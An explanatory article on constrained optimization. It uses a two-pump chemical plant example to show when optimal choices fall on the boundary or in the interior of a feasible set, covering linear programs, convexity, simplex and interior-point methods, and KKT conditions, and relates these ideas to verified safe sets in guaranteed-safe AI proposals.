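# When constrained optima lie on the boundary of the feasible set and when in its interior

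## What does it mean for the best permitted choice to lie on the boundary or inside?

Constrained optimization is the mathematics of finding the best choice that certain rules permit. An engineer who wants the cheapest tin can that holds a given volume has such a problem, and so does a trader with a fixed budget and a small storeroom. If the best choice reaches at least one limit, for example by spending the whole budget or filling the storeroom, the optimum lies on the boundary of the set of permitted choices. If it leaves something to spare on every limit, the optimum lies in the interior. The distinction is old, and most people who use it work in engineering or economics. It now also matters in AI safety, because some researchers propose to let powerful AI systems choose only among actions that someone has proved safe. An optimizer under such a rule might choose an action well inside the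 safe region or right at its edge.

Rockafellar (2007), in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, describes an optimization problem as maximizing or minimizing a function over a set that represents the choices available. The function is the objective. The conditions that say which choices are available are the constraints, and a common way to write the whole problem is

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

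Here x is the full list of numbers that the decision maker can set, f(x) is the score of that choice, each gᵢ measures something with a limit on it (cost, pressure, storage space), and bᵢ is the limit. A choice that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and the feasible choices form the feasible set, C = {x : gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every i}. An "at least" rule can be written the same way by changing signs, since x ≥ 0 is equivalent to −x ≤ 0. Rockafellar minimizes, as does much of the field, but maximizing a function is the same as minimizing its negative, so the theory carries over with some signs flipped.

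### A plant with two flow rates

Suppose a chemical plant pumps two liquids into a tank, the first at rate x and the second at rate y, and suppose its engineers have verified that it runs safely as long as

x + y ≤ 10, x ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

A choice is now a pair (x, y). The four inequalities define a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10). Two of the four limiting lines cross at each corner. The lines x + y = 10 and y = 0 cross at (10, 0), but that point is outside the region because it violates x ≤ 6.

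The region is convex, which means that the straight segment between any two feasible points contains only feasible points. In symbols, if p and q are in C and 0 < t < 1, then (1 − t)p + tq is in C. For instance, the point (3, 5), halfway between the corners (6, 0) and (0, 10), is feasible. Rockafellar remarks that the everyday word suggests something bulging, while the mathematical term only rules out dents, gaps and holes. Linear constraints always give a convex set, because each one restricts the points to one side of a straight line (or of a plane, in higher dimensions), and the overlap of convex sets is convex.

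The point (3, 4) is an interior point. A disk of radius 2 around it fits inside the region, so the operator can turn either pump, or both, up or down a little without breaking a rule. In general, a point p is interior if there is some r > 0 such that every point within distance r of p is feasible. A feasible point with no such r is a boundary point. The point (4, 6) is a boundary point because the total flow there is exactly 10, and increasing both flows by any amount leaves the region.

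The slack of a constraint at a point p is the difference between its limit and its value at p, sᵢ = bᵢ − gᵢ(p). The constraint is active at p when its slack is zero, that is, when gᵢ(p) = bᵢ.

| Point | Slack in x + y ≤ 10 | Slack in x ≤ 6 | Slack in x ≥ 0 | Slack in y ≥ 0 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | interior |
| (4, 6) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | boundary, on an edge |
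| (6, 4) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | boundary, at a vertex |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | boundary, at a vertex |

A vertex is a corner of the feasible set C. Formally, a point p in C is a vertex if no two other feasible points q and s satisfy p = (1 − t)q + ts for some t between 0 and 1. The point (4, 6) is not a vertex because it is the midpoint of the feasible points (3, 7) and (5, 5). No such pair exists for (6, 4), so it is a vertex.

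For the plant, the table is enough to tell inside from edge. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski note in *Mathematical Essentials for Convex Optimization* that when a finite list of linear inequalities defines a region, its interior consists of the points that satisfy all of them strictly (leaving aside trivial inequalities in which every coefficient is zero). This can fail for an infinite list. Their counterexample is x ≤ 1, x ≤ 1/2, x ≤ 1/3 and so on, which permits exactly the numbers up to and including 0. At x = 0 every constraint has slack, yet 0 is the edge of the set.

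The size of a slack also depends on how the rule is written. Rewriting the first rule as 2x + 2y ≤ 20 permits the same flows but doubles the slack at (3, 4) from 3 to 6, while the geometric distance from (3, 4) to that edge stays at about 2.1. This kind of rescaling does not change whether a slack is zero or positive, and the boundary depends only on that.

All the inequalities so far deliberately allow equality, because without it there might be no best choice to locate. If the engineers had required x < 6, an operator who wanted as much of the first liquid as possible would have no best choice, since any amount below 6 could be increased slightly and still be below 6. The plant's region includes its edges and does not extend to infinity, so a standard result of calculus guarantees that any continuous objective reaches its maximum at one or more points in the region. Rockafellar uses this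 result as his starting point for the existence of solutions.

### Boundary relative to which constraints?

Whether a point is on the boundary depends on the set, and the set depends on which constraints someone wrote down. Suppose the plant's first pump can physically deliver 9, and the limit of 6 comes from the safety analysis. Then (6, 2) is on the boundary of the verified region but well inside the region of what the pumps can do. Rockafellar also distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones, such as a designer's demand for a strength coefficient of at least 0.78 when the designer would accept 0.76 after learning what the difference costs. Soft constraints often work better as penalties in the objective, and moving one there removes an edge from the feasible set.

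Equality constraints can make the distinction between boundary and interior uninformative. *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimization, contains two examples that differ in one symbol. In one, the feasible points satisfy u² + v² = 2, which is a circle without the area it encloses. In the other, they satisfy u² + v² ≤ 2, which is the whole disk. In both, u + v is largest at (1, 1). Knowing that this point lies on the boundary helps locate it in the disk, since most of the disk is interior. It doesn't help on the circle, where every point is a boundary point because a small step off the curve always violates the constraint.

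The same thing happens at the plant if a customer orders a total flow of exactly 8. The feasible set shrinks to the segment from (0, 8) to (6, 2), and a segment in the plane has no interior. Still, (3, 5) is in the middle of the segment and (6, 2) is at its end, and the relative interior captures this difference. A point is in the relative interior if all small enough moves within the smallest flat space containing the set (here the line x + y = 8) stay feasible. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski show that the relative interior of a segment is everything except its two endpoints, and that every nonempty convex set has at least one relative interior point.

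This repair does not work for the circle, since the circle is not convex and the smallest flat space containing it is the entire plane. With curved equality constraints, it makes sense to check whether any of the inequality constraints are active at the best point. The textbook definition of the active set in *Theory of Constrained Optimization* includes the equality constraints at every feasible point, so a nonempty active set can indicate an edge only after the equalities are excluded.

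Rewriting a problem in an equivalent form can leave its feasible set with no ordinary interior. Optimization software often replaces an inequality such as x + y ≤ 10 with the equation x + y + s = 10 and the condition s ≥ 0, where the "slack variable" s is the unused part of the limit. The plant's problem then has three variables, and its feasible set is a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, so every point of it is a boundary point in the ordinary sense. The point (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 3), which has as much room around it within the limits as before, and the relative interior correctly includes it.

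A point on the boundary of one set can be in the relative interior of a smaller set. PlanetMath's *relative interior* (2013), an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of a flat square that forms one face of a solid cube. The middle of the square is in the square's relative interior, but it is on the surface of the cube. At the plant, switching off the second pump adds the constraint y = 0 and leaves only the segment from (0, 0) to (6, 0). The point (3, 0) was on the boundary of the original region but is in the relative interior of this segment, so an added constraint can turn a boundary point into a relative interior point even though the flow rates stay the same.

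### Where a verified safe set comes from

The plant's engineers needed some way to arrive at their four inequalities. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods for AI systems in general, all of which aim to provide a quantitative guarantee that a system meets a safety requirement. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers can always miss a failure. Their proposal has three components.

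The world model is a mathematical description of what happens in the world when the AI system takes a given action. For the plant, it might be a set of equations that predict the pressure in the tank from x and y. In the formal version, it returns a set of probability distributions for each state of the world and each action, so engineers who cannot say how a human operator will react can include every reaction they consider possible. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to err on the side of including too much.

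The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that the pressure never exceed a certain value. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (a rule that picks the system's next action from what it has observed and done so far). Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications whose value could rise without limit, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which reduces the incentive to keep optimizing it.

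The verifier calculates or estimates that number and provides a proof or other checkable assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier may not have covered every case, but we know how much it has missed.

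In the paper's formal definition, a system is guaranteed safe if the verifier assigns its policy a value within some permissible range. The definition applies to one policy at a time, but all the policies that would pass form a feasible set like the plant's. This is a verified safe set, meaning the choices proved to meet a safety specification relative to a model of the world. If the specification measures the probability that the pressure stays within bounds, and the permissible range begins at 0.999, then a policy that the verifier puts at 0.9995 has a slack of 0.0005, and the constraint is active for a policy at exactly 0.999. The plant is a much simpler case, in which a choice is a fixed pair of flow rates and the proof requires checking only four inequalities.

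A proof of safety holds only relative to a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent. A cautious model can also exclude choices that would have been safe. The edge of a verified safe set is therefore the limit of what has been proved safe, which may be some way from where harm begins, and a choice on that edge leaves no margin for error in the model.

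Dalrymple and colleagues are explicitly agnostic about how developers build the AI system that proposes a policy or plan. They require the verifier to approve any output before it can affect the world. An optimizer may therefore search the verified safe set for whatever scores highest on a given objective. The specification determines the safe set, and the objective, which is a separate function, selects a point in it. Keeping the specification between 0 and 1 does not bound the objective.

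The engineers can verify the plant's whole region and still not know where in it the plant will run. The four constraints permit both (3, 4) and (6, 4). Suppose an objective ranks (3, 4) above every other pair. The plant then runs with slack on all four constraints. If the engineers could only verify flows up to x = 3, the same objective would still pick (3, 4), but that point would now lie on the boundary. Whether the highest-scoring choice lies on the boundary of a verified safe set therefore depends on both the objective and the set.

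## Why does a linear objective finish at a corner?

Each added unit of a quantity changes a linear objective by the same amount, however much of it there is already. Suppose the plant earns 3 for each unit of the first liquid and 2 for each unit of the second, so that f(x, y) = 3x + 2y. With n variables, the formula is f(x) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, or c·x for short. The problem of maximizing such an objective under linear constraints is called a linear program.

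A linear objective with at least one nonzero coefficient never has its best point in the interior of the feasible set, whatever the set's shape. If the set is bounded and has flat sides, at least one of its vertices is optimal.

### No interior point is best

The gradient of an objective lists its rates of change, one per variable, and points in the direction of steepest increase. For a linear objective it is the same vector c everywhere. From an interior point p with feasible room of radius r around it, the operator can move a distance r/2 along the gradient, to q = p + (r/2)c/|c|, where |c| is the length of c. The gain is

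f(q) − f(p) = (r/2)|c| > 0,

so p was not the best choice. At (3, 4), for example, the plant earns 17. The gradient (3, 2) has a length of about 3.6, and a move of length 1 along it leads to about (3.8, 4.6), which is feasible and earns about 20.6.

This argument works as long as there is some room around p. On a flat set, such as the segment x + y = 8 from the customer's order, the move also has to stay within the set. The objective 3x + 2y improves along that segment until it reaches (6, 2), but the objective x + y equals 8 everywhere on it, so every point is optimal, including those in the middle. For flat sets, then, the objective must vary over the feasible set.

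### Some vertex is best

Any point of a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of the region's vertices. To find the weights for (3, 4), draw a line from (0, 0) through (3, 4). It leaves the region at about (4.3, 5.7), on the edge between (6, 4) and (0, 10). That exit point is an average of the two ends of the edge, and (3, 4) is an average of the exit point and (0, 0). Working out the weights gives

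(3, 4) = 0.3 · (0, 0) + 0.5 · (6, 4) + 0.2 · (0, 10).

Three vertices were enough here. In n dimensions, n + 1 vertices are always enough, by a theorem of Minkowski and Carathéodory. *NP/CLP Equivalence* (2015), a paper on sparse solutions of equations, uses the theorem for a similar purpose.

The value of a linear objective at an average of points is the same average of its values at those points. In the example, 17 = 0.3 · 0 + 0.5 · 26 + 0.2 · 20. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of the three vertices must score 17 or more. In general, if p = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ, where the v's are vertices and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, then

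f(p) = w₁f(v₁) + … + wₖf(vₖ) ≤ the largest of f(v₁), …, f(vₖ).

So no feasible point can beat the best vertex. At the plant's four vertices, the objective is 0 at (0, 0), 18 at (6, 0), 26 at (6, 4) and 20 at (0, 10), so the plant runs at (6, 4). The limits x ≤ 6 and x + y ≤ 10 are both active there, and loosening either would raise the best value at a rate called that limit's multiplier. The proof does not depend on having two variables, and it also applies to linear programs whose variables describe policies.

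*LP Formulation and Geometry*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the same result. The choices that earn a given amount lie on a straight line, 3x + 2y = constant. As this line slides outward in the direction of the gradient, it last touches the region at either a single vertex or a whole edge.

### Ties, and sets without a best vertex

Suppose both liquids earn 1 per unit, so that f = x + y. The vertices (6, 4) and (0, 10) both earn 10, and so does every point between them, such as (4, 6). If an optimal point is a weighted average of several vertices, every vertex with positive weight must also be optimal, because a lower value at any of them would bring the average below the maximum. The optimal points of a bounded linear program form a face of the feasible set, which can be a vertex, an edge or a flat side of higher dimension. *Solutions of Linear Programs*, lecture notes from Queen Mary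 University of London, observes that the number of optimal points is therefore either one or infinite. So a linear objective on a set like the plant's always has an optimal vertex, but it may also have optimal points that are not vertices.

A tie requires the gradient to be exactly perpendicular to an edge or face, so a tiny change in the objective can break it. With 1.001x + y, the only best point is (6, 4). With x + 1.001y, it is at the other end of the edge, (0, 10), where the first pump is off. Bachir (2018), in *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets*, proves a general result of this kind, in which adding an arbitrarily small linear term leaves a single best point, at a vertex.

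If the engineers remove the limit x + y ≤ 10, the second flow, y, can grow forever and 3x + 2y has no maximum. The objective 3x − 2y still has a maximum of 18 at (6, 0), so a linear objective on an unbounded set lacks a maximum only if it keeps increasing in some direction in which the set extends forever.

A feasible set can also have no vertices. Suppose x + y ≤ 10 is the only constraint and x and y may be negative, so the feasible set is a half-plane. The objective x + y reaches its maximum of 10 everywhere on the edge, but no point on the edge is a vertex because each lies between two others. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an MIT optimization course, gives the general rule for nonempty sets defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. If such a set contains no complete straight line, every linear objective either improves without limit or has an optimal vertex. This guarantee fails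 for sets that contain a line.

### Convex objectives end there too

The averaging proof works for more than linear objectives. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points never exceeds the same mixture of their values:

f((1 − t)p + tq) ≤ (1 − t)f(p) + tf(q) for 0 < t < 1.

When an objective of one variable is convex, each further unit adds at least as much to the objective as the one before. The value of a convex objective at an average of vertices is at most the average of its values at those vertices, which is at most the largest of them.

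Bauer's maximum principle is the general theorem that every continuous convex function on a nonempty, compact, convex set reaches its maximum at some extreme point. In finite dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded, and "extreme point" is the usual name for a vertex when the set may have curved sides. Bachir states the principle for upper semicontinuous functions, which may jump as long as the value at the jump is the higher one, and for sets in infinite-dimensional spaces.

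For instance, let the objective be the squared distance from (3, 4), (x − 3)² + (y − 4)². Its gradient is zero at (3, 4), so the argument about moving along the gradient does not rule out a maximum there. But the objective is 0 at that point, its lowest value in the region. Its values at the vertices are 25, 25, 9 and 45, and the maximum is the 45 at (0, 10).

More generally, a convex objective that has its maximum at an interior point p of a convex set must be constant on the set. For any other feasible point q, the segment from q to p can be extended slightly past p to a feasible point s. The value at p is at most a weighted average of the values at q and s. Neither of these values can exceed the value at p, so both must equal it.

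The vertex result holds whenever the objective is quasiconvex, which is a weaker condition than convexity. A function is quasiconvex if its value at a mixture of two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The objective √(3x + 2y) is quasiconvex but not convex. Each extra unit adds less to it than the last, but it ranks the plant's choices exactly as 3x + 2y does. Its best point is therefore still (6, 4), so diminishing returns alone did not move the optimum into the interior.

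### Round sets and sets with a notch

Suppose the engineers had verified only the disk of radius 2 around (3, 4). The maximum of 3x + 2y is then where a line from the center in the direction of the gradient meets the circle, at about (4.7, 5.1), and the plant earns about 24.2 there. The optimum is on the boundary again, but a circle has no corners in the everyday sense. By the formal definition, every point on the circle is a vertex, because none lies between two other points of the disk, so Bauer's principle holds but only narrows the search to the whole circle. As the objective changes, the best point slides gradually around the circle, whereas on the original region it stays at one vertex until it jumps to another.

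If vibration makes every combination in the original region with x > 4 and y > 2 unsafe, excluding those combinations cuts a notch out of the region, which is then no longer convex. There is still no interior optimum, because the gradient argument does not depend on convexity. The best point for 3x + 2y is now (4, 6), where its value is 24.

It is tempting to say that the vertex result fails on such sets, but that is too strong. Bachir shows that on a closed and bounded set, convex or not, a convex objective still reaches its maximum at an extreme point. Chen, He and colleagues (2017), in *The discrete moment problem with nonconvex shape constraints*, rely on a similar fact to find worst-case probability distributions, where the feasible sets are not convex. What fails is much of what makes the result useful:

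- A corner in the drawing need not be a vertex. The inner corner of the notch, (4, 2), is halfway between the feasible points (3, 2) and (5, 2).
- A vertex can beat every feasible point near it and still not be the best. The point (6, 2) scores 22 and has no better neighbor, so an optimizer that only compares nearby points can get stuck there.
- The points between two tied vertices need not be feasible. With 2x + y, both (6, 2) and (4, 6) score 14, but the point halfway between them, (5, 4), is unsafe.

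The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and here it partly fills the notch. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (2022), a paper on blockchain fees, proves that replacing a set with its convex hull leaves the maximum of a linear objective unchanged but may change which points reach it. For 2x + y, the maximum over the hull is still 14, but the unsafe point (5, 4) now reaches it too.

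### The route to the corner

Checking every vertex to find the best one is often impractical, since a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices. Dantzig and others developed the simplex method in the late 1940s, according to *PDLP* (2025), a paper on large linear programs. The method starts at one vertex and moves to better ones. At the plant, it could go from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and then to (6, 4), where both neighboring vertices are worse. It can safely stop there because the region is convex. If a better feasible point existed, the whole segment from (6, 4) to that point would be feasible, and the objective would rise along it from the start.

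The walk can be long, since OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture said that the length of the shortest walk along edges between any two vertices is bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes this result and a second one from OpenAI, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however large the numbers in the problem are.

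Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method that only visits exact vertices can run in polynomial time on every problem, but sees little practical relevance in this result. The counterexamples have astronomically many dimensions, and real simplex software uses tricks such as slightly perturbing the limits.

Interior-point methods take a different route. They add a term to the objective that penalizes small slacks, and then shrink that term. For the plant, the optimizer maximizes

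3x + 2y + μ[ln(10 − x − y) + ln(6 − x) + ln x + ln y]

for smaller and smaller μ > 0. Each logarithm falls toward minus infinity as its slack approaches zero, so the best point of the combined function, which is no longer linear, is always in the interior. As μ shrinks, these points trace a curve, the central path, which ends at the optimal vertex.

| μ | Best point of the combined function | 3x + 2y | Slack in x ≤ 6 | Slack in x + y ≤ 10 |
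|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.55, 4.96) | 17.6 | 3.45 | 2.49 |
| 1 | (4.98, 4.57) | 24.1 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | (5.90, 4.05) | 25.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| limit as μ → 0 | (6, 4) | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping this calculation at μ = 0.1 gives a point with slack on all four constraints. Running the optimizer longer would remove that slack.

When several points are optimal, the method determines which one is returned. For f = x + y, the simplex method stops at (6, 4) or (0, 10), while the central path ends at about (2.43, 7.57), partway along the optimal edge. McCormick and Witzgall (1997) explain in *Limits of SUMT Trajectories in Convex Programming* that for linear programs the limit is the "analytic center" of the optimal face, the point on the face that maximizes the product of the slacks, excluding constraints that are active on the whole face. They also note that a redundant constraint can move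 an analytic center. If the engineers add the first pump's physical limit, x ≤ 9, the feasible set does not change, but the path ends at about (1.95, 8.05).

Solvers often follow an interior-point run with a procedure called crossover, which moves the answer to an optimal vertex. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025), a paper on solver software, gives several reasons to prefer a vertex, including that most variables are at one of their bounds there and that the simplex method can quickly update the solution after a small change to the problem. It also reports that users rarely turn crossover off. So even when every point on an edge is optimal, the plant will usually end up at a vertex.

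## How do the KKT conditions show which constraints hold the optimum back?

At (6, 4), two limits keep the plant's earnings, 3x + 2y, from exceeding 26. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions let us calculate each limit's multiplier. They also apply to curved objectives and constraints, and they help distinguish an optimum that a limit holds in place from one that would stay where it is without the limit.

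Kuhn and Tucker published the conditions in 1951 in *Nonlinear Programming*. William Karush had already proved the same result in his 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, and according to Cottle (2012), the theorem has been named after all three since about the early 1970s.

### A gradient balanced by normals

Suppose the plant runs at a feasible point p and the operator considers a small step d. To first order, the step changes the objective by ∇f(p)·d, where ∇f(p) is the objective's gradient at p, and it changes the left side of constraint i by ∇gᵢ(p)·d. The vector ∇gᵢ(p) is the constraint's normal, which is perpendicular to the edge and points out of the feasible set when the constraint is active.

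A constraint with slack at p permits any short enough step, while an active constraint permits only steps d that don't go outward, meaning those with ∇gᵢ(p)·d ≤ 0. If some step improves the objective and every active constraint permits it, p is not the best point, except in some odd cases described below.

With one active constraint, the improving steps fill the half-plane on the gradient's side, and the permitted steps fill the half-plane facing away from the constraint's normal. *Theory of Constrained Optimization* uses the disk u² + v² ≤ 2 to show that these half-planes fail to overlap only when a nonzero gradient and the normal point the same way, so that ∇f = λ∇g for some λ ≥ 0. For the objective u + v at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and the normal is (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. At (−1, −1), the equation holds with λ = −1/2, which is negative because the objective rises toward the inside of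 the disk. This point is the worst in the disk.

When several constraints are active at the optimum, the gradient must be a combination of their normals with no negative weights. Kuhn and Tucker derive this from a theorem about linear inequalities that they credit to Minkowski and Farkas. The gradient acts like a steady force pushing a ball across a table with walls. Each wall can push the ball back at a right angle but cannot pull it. The ball comes to rest where the pushes from the walls it touches cancel the force, and the other walls contribute nothing.

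For the problem of maximizing f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ, the KKT conditions at p are:

- Stationarity: ∇f(p) = λ₁∇g₁(p) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(p).
- Primal feasibility: gᵢ(p) ≤ bᵢ for every i.
- Dual feasibility: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ(p)) = 0 for every i.

"Primal" refers to the original problem, and "dual" to a second problem whose variables are the multipliers. Complementary slackness means that a constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero (Farina, 2025, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*). An equality constraint can have a multiplier of either sign, because the objective could improve on either side of the constraint.

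If a multiplier is positive, its constraint must therefore be active. If every multiplier is zero, stationarity reduces to ∇f(p) = 0, as in a problem without constraints. This always happens at an interior optimum, where no constraint is active, but it can also happen on the boundary. For example, if the engineers had verified flows only up to x = 3 and the objective peaked at (3, 4), the optimum would lie on the edge x = 3 and the gradient there would be zero.

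### Four objectives at the plant

The plant's constraints have normals (1, 1) for x + y ≤ 10, (1, 0) for x ≤ 6, (−1, 0) for x ≥ 0 and (0, −1) for y ≥ 0. The table applies the KKT conditions to four objectives. The constraints x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 have slack at every optimum in the table, so their multipliers are zero.

| Objective | Best point | Gradient there | Multiplier of x + y ≤ 10 | Multiplier of x ≤ 6 | Position |
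|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | (6, 4) | (3, 2) | 2 | 1 | vertex |
| −(x − 7)² − (y − 7)² | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | edge |
| −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | interior |
| −(x − 8)² − (y − 6)² | (6, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | vertex |

For 3x + 2y, stationarity at (6, 4) is (3, 2) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, 0), and both weights are positive. The neighboring vertex (6, 0) fails the test because its active constraints, x ≤ 6 and y ≥ 0, can balance the gradient only with a negative weight: (3, 2) = 3·(1, 0) − 2·(0, −1). The weight of −2 means that the plant gains 2 for each unit it raises y above 0, which is the step the simplex method takes next. *An elementary proof of linear programming optimality conditions without using Farkas' lemma* (2014) proves in general that a vertex with as many active constraints as variables is optimal exactly when no inequality has a negative multiplier.

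The second objective peaks at (7, 7), outside the region, and falls with the squared distance from that point, so its best feasible point is the closest one, (5, 5). The gradient there is (4, 4) = 4·(1, 1), a multiple of a single constraint's normal, so the optimum doesn't have to be at a corner. This objective is strictly concave, meaning its value at a weighted average of two distinct points exceeds the same weighted average of their values. Its optimum is still on the boundary because the objective keeps increasing toward (7, 7) right up to the edge of the region.

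If the peak moves to (3, 4), the gradient is zero at a feasible point, so every multiplier is zero and no constraint holds the optimum back. If the peak is at (8, 6), the optimum returns to the vertex (6, 4), where the gradient is now (4, 4) = 4·(1, 1) + 0·(1, 0). Both limits are active, but only the total-flow limit, with multiplier 4, holds the optimum back. The limit x ≤ 6 has multiplier 0, and removing it would leave the optimum at (6, 4).

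### An optimum without multipliers

Some optima don't satisfy the KKT conditions. Kuhn and Tucker's counterexample maximizes x subject to y ≤ (1 − x)³, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The feasible set narrows to a spike whose tip, (1, 0), is the best point. The objective's gradient is (1, 0), but the active normals at the tip are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no combination of them equals the gradient. As Farina explains, the straight-line approximation of the curved constraint at the tip is y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, it leaves the whole line y = 0, so the approximation no longer prevents x from exceeding 1.

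A multiplier is the rate at which the best value changes as a constraint is loosened, and here that rate is infinite. Loosening the curved constraint to y ≤ (1 − x)³ + 0.001 raises the best value from 1 to 1.1, an increase 100 times as large as the loosening, and this ratio grows without limit as the loosening shrinks.

A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules out such cases, so that every optimum satisfies the KKT conditions. Farina covers several, including these:

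- All constraints are linear. The plant qualifies on this ground, whatever differentiable objective it has.
- The active constraints have continuous derivatives, and their normals are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.
- Slater's condition: the active inequality constraints have convex functions gᵢ, the equality constraints are linear, and some feasible point has slack on all of those inequalities.

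The last requirement in Slater's condition matters even for simple convex problems. The constraint x² ≤ 0 allows only x = 0, where the gradient of x² is 0, so no multiplier can balance the gradient of an objective such as −x.

The KKT conditions depend on how a limit is written as well as on the limit itself. Writing x ≤ 6 as (x − 6)³ ≤ 0 leaves the feasible set unchanged, but the normal at x = 6 becomes (0, 0). That leaves only (1, 1) to balance (3, 2) at (6, 4), and no multiple of (1, 1) equals (3, 2).

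### When the conditions prove that a point is best

The KKT conditions are sufficient when the objective is concave and every gᵢ is convex, which makes the feasible set convex. (A concave objective's value at a mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of their values.) No constraint qualification is necessary for this direction. Farina's proof, with the signs changed for maximization, uses the function

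L(q) = f(q) + λ₁(b₁ − g₁(q)) + … + λₘ(bₘ − gₘ(q)),

which adds to the objective a payment of λᵢ per unit of slack. L is concave, and stationarity makes its gradient zero at p, so L is highest at p. For any feasible q,

f(q) ≤ L(q) ≤ L(p) = f(p).

The first inequality holds because the payments are never negative, and the last equality because complementary slackness makes them all zero at p.

The point (6, 4) maximizes 3x + 2y because every feasible point satisfies 3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·10 + 6 = 26, and (6, 4) reaches 26. Gleich (2025), in *Optimality and Duality for Linear Programs*, shows that this argument works for every linear program, so the KKT conditions are necessary and sufficient for optimality in these problems.

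If the objective isn't concave, the KKT conditions can hold even at the worst feasible point. For example, when maximizing the squared distance from (3, 4), the point (3, 4) itself satisfies them with all multipliers zero. Rockafellar gives a second-order test that rules out this point when the feasible set has flat sides. The test requires that the objective not curve upward in any permitted direction along which its first-order change is zero.

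A feasible set that isn't convex causes a different problem, because a point can satisfy the KKT conditions and still be only a local optimum. In an example from *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, the feasible points lie on or above the wave v = cos u, and the objective, −(v + 100)² − 0.01u², has a single peak far below the wave. Near u = 0, every trough has a point close to its bottom that satisfies the KKT conditions and beats all its feasible neighbors, but only the two closest to u = 0 are global optima.

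A zero multiplier is also weaker evidence that a constraint isn't holding the optimum back when the objective isn't concave. Suppose the objective has a hill of height 10 at (3, 4) and a narrow hill of height 20 at (8, 1). The plant runs at (3, 4), where the limit x ≤ 6 has a slack of 3 and a multiplier of zero. Deleting that limit would still move the optimum to (8, 1). A multiplier describes what happens near the optimum, and this settles the matter for the whole set only when the objective is concave and the set is convex.

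### Active, with a multiplier of zero

With the peak at (8, 6), the limit x ≤ 6 has zero slack and a zero multiplier. Complementary slackness allows this because it only requires at least one of the two to be zero. *Strict Complementarity in MaxCut SDP* (de Carli Silva and Tunçel, 2018) defines strict complementarity as the stronger condition that exactly one of them is zero for every constraint.

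Tiny changes restore strict complementarity at the plant. With the peak at (8.1, 6), the best point is still (6, 4), but the multipliers are 4 for the total-flow limit and 0.2 for x ≤ 6. With the peak at (7.9, 6), the best point moves to (5.95, 4.05), where x ≤ 6 has slack. Changing the total-flow limit also restores it. Lowering the limit to 9.8 gives x ≤ 6 slack, and raising it to 10.2 gives x ≤ 6 a multiplier of 0.4. *kFW* (2020), a paper on optimization algorithms, has an example with n variables that must add up to 1. At the optimum, n − 1 of them are at their lower bound of zero with zero multipliers, and raising the required total slightly makes all of them positive.

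Strict complementarity is typical. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization*, prove that for almost every linear term added to a concave objective, there is at most one optimum, and it satisfies a general form of strict complementarity. Adding a linear term to one of the plant's quadratic objectives shifts its peak. Strict complementarity fails only when the peak lies on the region's outline or on a ray that leaves a corner in the direction of a normal, as (8, 6) does. These lines have no area, so a peak chosen at random from a square would miss them with probability 1. *The Generic Nature of Optimality Conditions in Nonlinear Programming* proves a similar result for almost all problems in certain families that need not be convex.

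Linear programs have a stronger guarantee. De Carli Silva and Tunçel note that whenever a linear program and its dual both have feasible points, some optimal point and optimal multipliers form a strictly complementary pair. An optimal vertex need not belong to such a pair. With the objective x + y, the constraint x ≤ 6 is active at the vertex (6, 4), but its multiplier is zero. The point (4, 6) is also optimal, and the constraint is slack there.

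This guarantee does not extend to semidefinite programs, where the unknown is a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Strict complementarity still holds for almost all objectives under mild conditions. *Low-Rank Extragradient Methods for Scalable Semidefinite Optimization* (2024) reports finding it in real instances of Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight.

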